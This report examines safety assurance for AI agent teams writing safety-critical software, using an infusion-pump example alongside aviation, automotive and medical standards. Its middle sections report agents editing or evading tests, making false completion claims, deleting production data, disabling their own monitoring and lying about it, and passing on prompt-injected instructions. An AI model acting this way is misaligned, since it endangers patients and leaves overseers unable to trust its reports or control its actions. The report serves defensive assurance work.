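# Safety assurance for autonomous multi-agent software engineering in high-stakes domains

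## Critical software, agent teams and what assurance means

Software is safety-critical when a fault in it can kill or injure someone, or can disable a service that lives depend on. Such software runs flight controls, car brakes, radiotherapy machines and the shutdown systems of chemical plants. Before releasing a program, engineers in these industries must gather evidence, under written rules, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Assurance is the justified confidence that this evidence supports. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Activity Overview* describes it as confidence that software has no vulnerabilities, whether planted or accidental, functions as intended, and does not function in unintended ways. The absence of unintended behaviour is the hardest to show, because nobody can list everything a program should not do.

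The rules were developed when people wrote the code, but much new code now comes from agents. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as an editor, a compiler or a deployment system. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a 2026 report from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large border and justice databases, distinguishes agents, which complete complex tasks by themselves, from older coding assistants, which respond to a single prompt. An agent team is a group of agents with divided roles working on the same software. The open question is what evidence and controls such a team would need before it worked on a brake controller or a ventilator.

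By late 2026 agent teams were doing very large jobs in commercial software, though none of the three programs described here is safety-critical. In May the engineer Jarred Sumner used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at once to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The job covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. Sumner, an Anthropic employee, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the new version passed Bun's whole test suite with no test skipped or deleted, but still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working), all since fixed. GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent produced 800,000 lines of production Rust, according to Toub (2026) in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. Jovanović (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*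 that agents wrote most of it in about 14.5 weeks for roughly $120,000 in model usage, and that teammates reviewed the work but no human read all the lines. Brekelmans (2026) reports in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* that nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 changes in one day, 21 October, into the service behind the office assistant Copilot Cowork.

Two of the three cases are also rewrites, which suit agents unusually well because the old program acts as a specification against which a team can check the new one. However, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) observes that agents miss the old system's hidden behaviour. A change to a medical device seldom comes with a working original to copy.

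### The infusion pump

A hospital infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse types in. Its software must refuse any rate above a set limit and sound an alarm. Suppose the limit is 10 milligrams an hour. The pump may run at exactly 10, but if a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0, the alarm sounds and the pump does not start.

The manufacturer now wants a separate limit for each drug, where one limit used to cover them all, and gives the job to an agent team. The edit is small, perhaps a table of limits and a changed comparison. The hazard behind it is large. (A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in foreseeable conditions; here, a pump running faster than the patient can bear.)

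### Integrity levels

How much evidence the pump change needs depends on how much harm the worst failure would cause. Each industry grades its software on roughly that basis, and the grade, or integrity level, sets how rigorously people must develop and check it. The letter grades can confuse newcomers because A is the most serious grade in aviation but the least serious in cars and medical devices.

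| Sector | Standard | Grades, mildest first | What sets the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | DO-178C | E, D, C, B, A | Effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it |
| Industrial control | IEC 61508 | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How far the safety function must reduce a risk |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | Class A, B, C | Possible injury, after controls outside the software |

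The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls and autopilots as examples of level A aviation software, braking systems as level B and flight management systems as level C. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 26 objectives that a developer must meet at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. There are none at level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but the number that require someone other than the developer rises from 21 to 33. This requirement clearly matters for a team of agents that may all be copies of one model. US rules for commercial space launches take the same approach. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 450.141-1*, an applicant grades each safety-related computing item by its criticality and adopts a development process to match.

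IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) to each safety function rather than to the whole machine. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 tolerates at most one failure in 10 demands and SIL 4 at most one in 10,000, with each level ten times stricter than the one below. These figures suit hardware, whose parts wear out at measurable rates, but a software fault is present in every copy from the first day and appears whenever the wrong input arrives. For software, the SIL therefore mainly governs the methods used, with stricter techniques at each higher level. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026. Among the edition's changes, IEC (2026) lists a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved, which is roughly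 the confidence that its makers kept design faults out.

The new edition also mentions AI, but only AI inside the safety system. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a summary of the draft, the standard applies directly to one class of AI algorithm and to a second class only with extra requirements. A pump check written as a few lines of ordinary code contains no AI, even if agents wrote it.

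Car makers work out the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) by adding three scores: severity of injury (1 to 3), how often the driving situation arises (1 to 4) and how hard it is for the driver to keep control (1 to 3). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. Steering that turns by itself at motorway speed scores 10.

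MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?* explains that medical device software is class A if it cannot cause injury, class B if it can cause only non-serious injury, and class C if it can cause serious injury or death. According to MathWorks, the manufacturer starts from the worst hazardous situation that a malfunction could produce, after taking account of risk controls outside the software. The manufacturer cannot choose a lower class because a bug is unlikely, since the standard sets the probability of software failure at 1 for classification. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, complains that manufacturers overlook that this figure applies only to classification.

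An overdose of morphine can stop a patient's breathing, so the pump's check belongs in class C. It could drop to a lower class if a separate device, such as a mechanical flow restrictor, kept the flow safe whatever the program did. The three classes may become two, since NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft that merges B and C into a single upper level. In July 2026, however, the Johner Institute expected no final draft before 2028, and until a new edition appears, the 2015 text is the state of the art.

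### Verification and validation

Verification checks that software meets its specification, while validation checks that the specified software does what its users and surroundings need. Testing that the pump refuses a request for 10.1 milligrams an hour and sounds an alarm is verification. Validation covers whether 10 is the right limit on a ward where some patients tolerate far more, whether a nurse can hear this alarm over three others, and what happens when the pump refuses a dose that a doctor did order. Even perfect verification would not settle these questions, because it does not detect errors in the specification.

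The distinction between verification and validation matters more when agents do the work. A team of agents can run a test suite thousands of times, so without help it can get further with verification than with validation. Validation needs facts from the ward, most of which are not in the code repository. The Bun rewrite largely avoided this problem because its users already had the program and wanted the new version to do the same things. For its most important missions, NASA requires independent verification and validation, in which a separate group assesses both the products and how the project made them.

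### Evidence about the product and about the process

Product evidence describes the software itself and includes test results, reports from tools that search code for defects, and sometimes a mathematical proof. Process evidence records how the software was made, including who wrote the requirement, who reviewed the change and with what training, which compiler built it, and what happened to each defect report. NASA's definition of software assurance covers the conformance of both processes and products. Aviation relies heavily on process. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes the guidance in DO-178C as objectives for the life-cycle processes, activities that satisfy those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met.

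The standards rely on both testing and a disciplined process because neither is enough alone. If a pump accepts rates from 0.1 to 999.9 in steps of 0.1, for 200 drugs, it has about two million possible settings, and a computer can try them all. But a nurse may change the setting during an infusion, and there are about four trillion possible pairs of settings, so tests can cover only a sample. A disciplined process gives some reason to expect few faults among the untested cases. This is why, as the International Federation of Airworthiness puts it, you cannot test quality into a product at the end. But a team can complete every review and form and still ship a pump that compares milligrams with micrograms.

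Product evidence must also concern the exact build that ships, because a pump alarm could work in a debug build and be missing from the release. One of Bun's regressions happened this way, through a line that looked the same in Zig and Rust. Zig runs the code inside an assertion (a built-in check) in every build, but the Rust form that the agents chose drops that code from release builds, so a feature for reloading web pages worked in the developers' debug build and failed in the released one.

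Agents change what process evidence has to contain. Sumner's rule was to fix the process that generated the code rather than the code itself. When agents cleared compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, often with long comments defending them, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped within hours. That was good engineering, but it meant that the process changed over the 11 days. For a class C device, an assessor would want to know which instructions and which version of the model produced each line. The third edition of IEC 61508 adds detail on the competence of people, but a model that its maker replaces every few months has no equivalent of a training certificate. IEC (2010), the current part on software, does set requirements for support tools such as language translators and testing tools.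 Developers might therefore use tool qualification, the process of showing that engineers can rely on a tool without checking all its output. In any case, the developer must finally combine both kinds of evidence in a safety case, an argument that the system is safe for a given use.

### An agent team on the pump change

The pump job could go to a team with five roles. The planner reads the request and the existing code and divides the work into a table of limits, the comparison, the alarm message and the tests. A human may approve this plan or never see it. Coders then edit the files, preferably in separate copies of the code. About two minutes into Sumner's full run, agents sharing one copy began issuing commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work, so Sumner had to ban those commands and spread the agents over four copies.

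The tester compiles the result and runs it against a simulated pump. Failures go back to the coders, and this loop can repeat many times without human involvement. Next, the reviewer reads the change and approves or rejects it. In the Bun rewrite, each coder had at least two reviewers, also copies of Claude. They saw only the changed lines, not the coder's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Another agent applied their corrections. Finally, the releaser packages the software and deploys it to the pumps.

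When people say AI is "writing software", they may mean drafting, merging or deploying it, which are separate steps. A draft is a proposed change, which programmers call a pull request. It alters only the coder's own copy, and many drafts are never merged. In May 2025, Microsoft began a trial of a coding agent on the core code of .NET, its programming platform. Over ten months, the maintainers merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests, according to daily.dev's summary. Merging adds a change to the main copy, which everyone builds from. A bad merge can disrupt other people's work, but they can reverse it. Deploying installs the software on pumps in use. A hospital can restore the old version afterwards, but it cannot reverse doses the pumps have already given.

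Current teams involve humans at different points. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried the program by hand and pressed the merge button, but held back the versioned release, which was still a preview on 8 July. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had nevertheless run on the new Bun since its 17 June version, so the merged code had already reached users. GitHub left a shorter gap between merging and release. Its team merged one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, according to Engineer's Codex. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests with human review, which averages more than 6,000 lines each. At Copilot Cowork, the rate on that October day was about 135 merges per engineer, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour shift. Automated checks and agent reviewers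 examined every change, while the engineers concentrated on higher-risk changes and disagreements between reviewers. Brekelmans reports that agents there could propose changes but could not decide what was allowed to happen.

In the pump example, an agent's access rights would determine its control over what reaches the patient more than its job title would. If the reviewer's approval triggers the merge automatically, and the releaser has the credentials to update pumps, the reviewer's judgment of a few changed lines decides whether those changes are installed on the patient's pump.

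## How a team of coding agents can cause harm

A team of agents can produce a dangerous pump update even if no agent visibly malfunctions. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists send the manufacturer a list of limits that reads "morphine 10, fentanyl 200". The morphine limit is in milligrams an hour, as before. Fentanyl is roughly a hundred times as strong, so hospitals measure it in micrograms (thousandths of a milligram). A note under the list gives that unit.

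The planner copies the numbers and misses the note. The old software stored its one limit in milligrams, so the plan calls for a table with one limit per drug, all in milligrams. Each later step makes sense given the one before. The coder writes the table and a correct check that converts the nurse's entry to milligrams and refuses anything above the drug's limit. The tester, working from the same plan, checks that 200 milligrams an hour of fentanyl runs and that 200.1 sounds the alarm. Both tests pass. The reviewer finds 200 in both the request and the code, and approves. The releaser finds passing tests and an approval, and installs the update.

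The fentanyl limit is now a thousand times too high. A nurse who means 50.0 micrograms an hour but misses the decimal point enters 500. The pump should reject the entry, but it converts it to 0.5 milligrams, compares 0.5 with the limit of 200, and starts. No fentanyl entry can trigger the alarm, because the highest rate the pump accepts, 999.9 micrograms an hour, is just under 1 milligram. The morphine limit still works, so a quick trial with morphine would not reveal the error.

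Human teams also confuse units, but an agent team can take the mistake from request to release in an afternoon, perhaps without anyone who has worked on a hospital ward reading the table.

### Misread requests and ignored instructions

The planner's error has a close parallel in ordinary business software. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) reports tests that Columbia University researchers ran up to November 2025. The agents often misunderstood stated rules, such as pricing rules, and failed to fit them correctly into the existing program. They also repeatedly suppressed errors that they should have reported to the user. On the pump, a coder that did this might silence a warning about mismatched units. Newer models have since replaced the ones DAPLab tested, but the pattern also appears in a much larger study of real work.

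Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted a failure only where the developer objected to something in the conversation. They used a language model to pick out candidate episodes from each session, and a second pass discarded nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

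The episodes fell into seven forms. Some episodes had more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Form of failure | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misreads what the developer wants | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreports its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Writes faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
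| Misdiagnoses the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Does more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Runs a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

In 44% of the episodes of misread intent, the developer had left an important gap in the request and the agent filled it with a plausible guess. One agent took a request for pagination to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. The pump error would belong in this group if the pharmacists had left out the note about micrograms. In the most common failure, the instruction was clear but the agent did something else. One agent was asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and it expanded the job into a full migration.

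Command-line sessions are more informative about agent teams because developers tend to delegate larger jobs in them and watch less closely. Failures were rarer in those sessions than in editors (0.051 per developer message compared with 0.132), but in half of them the agent broke an instruction. When a failure damaged a system, the damage also reached outside services more often in command-line sessions (7.8% of cases compared with 1.6%). Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the setting may not be the cause of these differences.

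In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 1,372 episodes damaged a system, but the damage was hard to reverse in only 11 of them. Most of those 11 involved an agent exceeding its authority, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation. These counts are rough because the model that graded severity matched the experts' answer only 64% of the time.

Tang and colleagues attribute much of the agents' apparent safety to developers who caught problems in time, so it doesn't show that agents are safe when left alone. In 91.5% of the 1,504 episodes whose ending appears in the log, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. Agents corrected themselves in 3%. That figure is low partly because the data leave out mistakes that an agent repaired before anyone complained. The data also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, and the fentanyl limit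 would be one of these. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers will keep catching problems in time as agents work for longer in the background.

The failure rate per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but violated instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining failures, while faulty code made up a shrinking share. Tang and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: training may reward what developers can easily measure, such as passing tests, more than obeying constraints or reporting honestly. If so, models will improve more at writing pump code than at following a note under a table.

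### Information lost between agents

Tang and colleagues merged the output of any helper agents into the main agent's turn, so their study reveals little about how teams fail. Researchers studying team failures usually start from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on where autonomous systems need human judgment, says MAST uses 14 failure modes to classify 1,642 records of agent runs from seven software frameworks for building teams. Human experts developed the categories by labelling runs and comparing their labels. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labelled the full collection.

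The 14 modes fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, including agents' roles and specifications; misalignment between agents; and failures to check the finished task. The fentanyl error involves all three. The plan specified the wrong unit, the note about micrograms never reached the other agents, and the tests checked the wrong thing. Improving one agent may not be enough, because a better coder would still have implemented the wrong plan.

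MAST is limited as evidence about current coding teams because its runs come from benchmark tasks with no real developer involved and use models that are now old. It is a better guide to how teams fail than to how often a 2026 team would fail.

How a team shares information also changes which failures are possible. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams whose members each hold private information, and compares their failures with those in MAST. Some failure modes in MAST, such as losing the conversation history, depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures arise only when information is private.

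If the pump team hides the coder's reasoning from reviewers, as Sumner did, the reviewers can't simply accept the coder's account, but they also miss any information that only the coder or planner had. A reviewer who sees a table of bare numbers cannot tell that one of them should be in micrograms. The team could give the reviewer the pharmacists' original list and still hide the coder's arguments, but someone has to decide in advance that the list matters.

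A claim can also seem better supported than it is after agents repeat it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from helper agents to users without verifying them. If the tester reports that "all limits work" and the lead agent repeats it, a manager may mistake the repetition for a second piece of evidence.

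### Weakened and evaded tests

The tester in the pump example made an honest mistake, at least in the sense that its tests followed the plan. Agents also produce passing results by changing or evading the tests. The clearest demonstration is ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that no agent can pass legitimately, so every pass is a sign of cheating. *Truthgate* (2026) recounts the benchmark's finding that leading models often passed anyway, especially on tasks drawn from real software projects.

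Some agents edited the tests. Others redefined the comparison operator so that a wrong answer counted as equal to the right one, or wrote special cases for the tested inputs. An agent writing a pump program could use such a special case to make the pump reject exactly 10.1 milligrams an hour, because that value is tested, but accept 10.2.

*SpecBench* (2026) uses tasks that agents can complete honestly. Its 30 large tasks range from parsers for a common data format to operating system kernels. Agents receive a specification and visible tests for each task. They passed the visible tests but fell short of the specification. In some extreme cases, they stored the expected answers in a lookup table instead of building the feature. In other cases, the features worked individually but did not share information. On a pump, for example, the new limits and the alarm could each pass their own tests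 while the alarm still used the old limit.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* likewise reports more than 100 solutions that its evaluators judged to be cheating. None of these figures measures how often agents cheat in ordinary work. In ImpossibleBench, for example, an agent can pass only by cheating, though it can instead stop and report that the task is impossible.

Real projects can create a similar conflict by accident. The pump's existing tests presumably include one requiring an alarm at any rate above 10 milligrams an hour. Once each drug has its own limit, that test is wrong for any drug with a higher limit, and somebody must change it. A rule that agents may never edit tests would therefore block legitimate work. A reviewer must judge whether each changed test reflects the new requirement or was changed only to make the code pass, and a report of "all tests passing" doesn't show which.

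### False reports of completion

Agents usually finish a job with a short account of what they changed and checked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that developers and later agents rely largely on this account to decide what to do next. The paper examines 339 false or unsupported claims and finds that 69.3% overstated success. The rest misreported what the agent had observed, cited evidence that did not support the claim, or gave faulty technical explanations. In one case, a user complained of missing database tables and the agent reported that it had fixed the routine that creates them, but the routine discarded every command it was supposed to run.

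The researchers started from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong. The sample therefore shows what false reports look like once caught, but not how common they are, and it probably underrepresents subtle ones.

Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reports in 22.6% of their failure episodes, which again is not a share of all sessions. In more than a quarter of these reports, the agent claimed to have met a condition the developer had set, despite visible evidence that it had not. The companies that make the models treat this as a current problem. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" when assessing its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding work.

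Adding an agent to check the reports does not remove the problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites evidence that language models acting as judges can rely on superficial signs of completion, such as confident closing language. The judge's own report may also be false. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that on 6 October 2026 a model OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. Coding and checking agents may also miss the same kinds of errors.

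A true report can still mislead. The pump team could truthfully write that it had added a limit for every drug and that all tests passed. A manager might conclude from this that the limits were correct, which the tests did not show.

### Destructive actions

The harms described so far require a bad version to reach a patient, but an agent with access to live systems can do damage before any release. The best-known case, from 2025, involved an agent made by Replit, a company that offers an online programming service. According to *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025), the agent reportedly deleted a production database, the one a business was actually using, despite a "code freeze", an instruction to change nothing. It also reportedly created 4,000 fictional users and produced false test results. The user had repeated some instructions 11 times in capital letters.

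The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". Navneet and Chandra warn that such language can mislead developers into crediting an agent with human understanding and giving it too much control as a result. They look for causes in the surrounding system: the experimental tool could reach live data, it had more permissions than it needed, and no human had to approve critical operations.

A similar loss followed in April 2026. Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, said that an agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. That is too fast for a human to notice and step in. Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, but Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane. For assurance, both views can be right, because an agent should not delete data unasked and a company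 should prevent a single unapproved action from doing so much damage.

OpenAI's October 2026 disclosures concern a different kind of target, the company's own internal safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), two agents weakened it while doing ordinary work, one making a repair and the other moving a program. Both considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user that it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents pursuing their tasks too doggedly, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

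These two cases may matter more to a pump maker than the deleted databases, because a business notices at once when its customer data disappears, while a missing monitor or alarm causes no visible trouble until someone needs it. An agent told to simplify the pump's code might remove a second check because it looked redundant.

Misbehavior by agents can also take months to discover. By 16 October OpenAI had published reports of 19 incidents, and Forlini reports that most took place in May or June but came to light only months later. OpenAI could still investigate its records, but a hospital whose pumps had run for three months with the wrong fentanyl limit might already have injured patients.

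### Hostile instructions

All the failures above can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also cause harm by hiding a command in a file that an agent is likely to read. This technique, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives text written by outsiders in the same stream as its instructions and cannot always tell the two apart. Agents read a lot of such text, including documentation, error messages and files in software packages.

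Navneet and Chandra note that the security organisation OWASP includes prompt injection in its widely used list of the ten main threats to applications built on language models, and that filters against it are not foolproof. In the pump team, the coder might read a poisoned file while looking up how to use a library of drug names. The coder's summary could then carry the hostile instruction to the tester or releaser, which had not opened the file and would see only a message from a trusted agent.

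An attacker also undermines any argument based on low failure rates. Accidental errors occur more or less anywhere in the code, but someone who wants to disable an alarm will target it and keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

### Hazard analysis of the development process

Safety engineers normally carry out hazard analysis on a product, listing the dangerous states it could reach and working back to the causes. The same analysis can cover the team that makes the product. For the pump project, the hazard might be that pumps in use enforce different limits from those the pharmacists approved.

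Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suits this purpose because it does not assume that every accident requires a component to fail. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* observes, accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed, and the fentanyl error is close to such a case. In STPA, a controller is anything that issues commands based on what it believes about the system it controls. Analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the control structure, showing who can command whom and what feedback comes back. Next they consider how each command could be unsafe, and finally they look for the circumstances that would lead a controller to issue it unsafely.

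The releaser's main command is to install a version on the pumps. STPA considers four ways in which this could contribute to the hazard.

| Problem with the command | Example | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The team has corrected the fentanyl limit, but the releaser never installs the correction | Another agent has wrongly reported that the update already went out |
| Given wrongly | The releaser installs the version with the 200-milligram limit | The tests and the approval both rest on the planner's misreading |
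| Given at the wrong time | The releaser installs an update while a pump is delivering a drug | The approval triggers installation, and the releaser has no data on which pumps are running |
| Stopped too soon | Half the wards receive the update, so one drug has two limits in the same hospital | The network fails, and the releaser records a partial installation as complete |

Analysts turn each row into a constraint on the design. The third row, for instance, becomes a rule that the releaser must be unable to install anything on a pump that is delivering a drug. The first row concerns delay, which is a hazard once a dangerous version is in use. A rule that freezes all releases whenever agents disagree could therefore leave the wrong limit in use on the ward. This hazard is easy to overlook because holding back a release seems safe.

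The last column also shows how heavily the releaser depends on feedback from other agents. Because agents often overstate success, the releaser should get its facts directly from the pumps and the test machinery wherever it can. STPA does not supply probabilities, though, so the manufacturer cannot use it to judge whether a false report is likely enough to justify the cost of a second source. It also depends on analysts who know both the ward and the agents well enough to imagine what could go wrong.

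The analysis should continue after an incident. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, a 2026 forum post by a verification specialist, criticises the public account of an earlier case in which an OpenAI model disobeyed its user. OpenAI's Model Spec already contained a requirement that the model should have followed, and the company's existing evaluations had missed the problem. The account never mentioned that requirement, although one of the fixes was to train the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. The post argues that, in safety-critical work, such an omission is a classic warning sign that the process itself has failed.

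In the pump example, changing 200 milligrams to 200 micrograms would correct only one number. The manufacturer would also have to find out why nothing connected the pharmacists' note to a test, and whether the entry for any other drug in the table has the same fault.

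## Qualifying agents as development tools

Engineers have long used software to make safety-critical software. Compilers translate code into machine instructions, generators turn diagrams into code, and checkers search for faults. A fault in any of these tools could lead to a fault in an aircraft or a pump, so safety standards limit how far engineers may rely on them. Of the existing rules, these come closest to covering a team of agents.

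The central rule in aviation is that a developer must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires and if nobody verifies the tool's output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software (a user group for the aviation standards), explains that a tool needs no qualification if the developer does not use it to meet any objective or if someone independently verifies its output. Aerospace projects typically do not qualify their compilers, for example, because they test the compiled program anyway.

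Qualification also applies to only one use of a tool. DO-178C defines it as the process of obtaining "certification credit" for a tool within a specific airborne system, meaning that the regulator counts the tool's work towards an objective. A vendor can sell a package of supporting evidence, but not an agent already qualified for every project.

### Three grading schemes

Aviation developers grade tools under DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe). They use three criteria to determine what a fault in the tool could do, then combine the result with the software's integrity level to assign a tool qualification level (TQL), with TQL-1 the strictest. Rapita Systems and the FAA's circular AC 20-115D give the same levels.

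| What a fault in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error, because the tool's output becomes part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, where the developer also uses the tool's result to justify cutting some other activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error, with no other activity cut | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

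According to the Forum, a TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. A generator that turns diagrams into level A source code is TQL-1 if nobody checks the code against the diagrams. Most tools are TQL-5. They can miss a fault but cannot introduce one, and the developer can qualify them as black boxes, without evidence of how their makers built them.

Criteria 2 and 3 differ in which checks the developer stops doing because of the tool. In *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, the aviation software specialist Pothon (2013) gives the example of a program that checks source code against a coding standard. Criterion 3 applies if the program replaces only that check. DO-178C relies on several overlapping checks, and criterion 2 applies if the developer also drops another one because of the program's result.

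Under ISO 26262, car makers rate a tool on impact and error detection. Its tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Its tool error detection is TD1 if the developer has high confidence that other steps would prevent or catch the resulting error, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 if it is lower. A TI1 tool has tool confidence level TCL1, which needs no qualification. A TI2 tool is TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, matching its detection rating.

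ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool. The developer can cite a record of successful use, evaluate how the maker developed the tool, validate the tool by testing it, or show that the maker followed a safety standard. The car's integrity level (ASIL) matters only when choosing among these methods. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, the standard most strongly recommends validation or development to a safety standard. A record of successful use applies only to the version of the tool that was used.

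IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50716 put tools into three classes. The output of a T1 tool cannot contribute to the executable program. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so its faults can hide defects but not create them. The output of a T3 tool, such as a compiler, can contribute to the executable program directly or indirectly. Under IEC 61508, T2 and T3 tools need a specification or manual, and developers must assess how much they rely on the tool and how it might fail. A T3 tool also needs evidence that it conforms to its specification, from past use, validation or both. Without that evidence, developers must have effective measures to control any failures that the tool's faults cause in the safety system.

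Under DO-330 and ISO 26262, thorough checking of a tool's output can remove the need to qualify the tool. IEC 61508 instead assigns a tool's T class only by what its output can affect, so a coding agent is T3 however carefully people review its code. The review counts later, as a measure against the tool's faults. The standard lists the text editor as an example of T1, but an editor that writes whole functions by itself could hardly stay in that class.

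### The pump team as a set of tools

The medical software standard, IEC 62304, has no comparable grades for tools. If aviation's rules covered the pump, level B would be the closest match, because level A applies only to failures that could kill many people, usually by destroying the aircraft, and a runaway pump kills one patient.

| Agent | If nobody independently checks its output | If somebody does |
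|---|---|---|
| Coder | Criterion 1, TQL-2 | No qualification, provided that people or qualified tools verify all the code |
| Tester | Criterion 3, TQL-5. If its results justify skipping a code review, criterion 2, TQL-4 | No qualification, provided that someone confirms that the tests are right, complete and really passed |
| Reviewer | Criterion 3, TQL-5. If its approval justifies less testing, criterion 2, TQL-4 | No qualification, provided that someone else reviews the same change |

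At level A only the coder's grade would change, to TQL-1.

Some of the checks in the last column take much more effort than others. A person can read the code that the coder produces, but the reviewer may produce only the word "approved". For a tool that could miss an error, the Forum's paper requires the independent check to confirm the activity that the tool replaced, and the only way to confirm a review is to repeat it. An unqualified reviewing agent may therefore find extra faults, but it cannot replace an independent review.

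These grades apply only if each agent keeps to its role. A reviewer that can edit the code falls under criterion 1, and so does a tester that can alter the pump program to make a test pass. The manufacturer could avoid the stricter grade by giving both agents read-only access to the program.

The planner also falls under criterion 1, because the Forum counts requirements, architecture and code as outputs that can carry an error into the software. In the fentanyl example, a person who checked the code against the planner's document would have verified the coder's work but missed the planner's error.

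A manufacturer that leaves the coder unqualified because the tester and reviewer check its work must qualify the tester and reviewer instead, since it is relying on them. The guidance in DO-330 also calls for "common cause avoidance" between a tool and its checker, through either separate development or a different technical approach. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, argues that two tools are not dissimilar if they share components such as libraries, and that even a shared programming language may disqualify them. Pothon published this as a personal view after the Forum failed to agree on the subject. Under any version of the test, though, it would be hard to show that copies of one model are dissimilar.

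### Testing a language model against the demands

If the manufacturer decides to qualify an agent, DO-330 requires it to start by writing down what the project needs from the tool and checking that this list is complete and relevant to the credit it wants. That is feasible for a narrow task, such as reporting every limit whose value or unit differs from the approved list, but nobody could fully test a requirement like "Write correct code for any request". From TQL-4 upwards, the tool's documents must also describe every function it has, which nobody can do for a general language model. The description must include functions the project does not need, so that engineers can analyse whether they could interfere.

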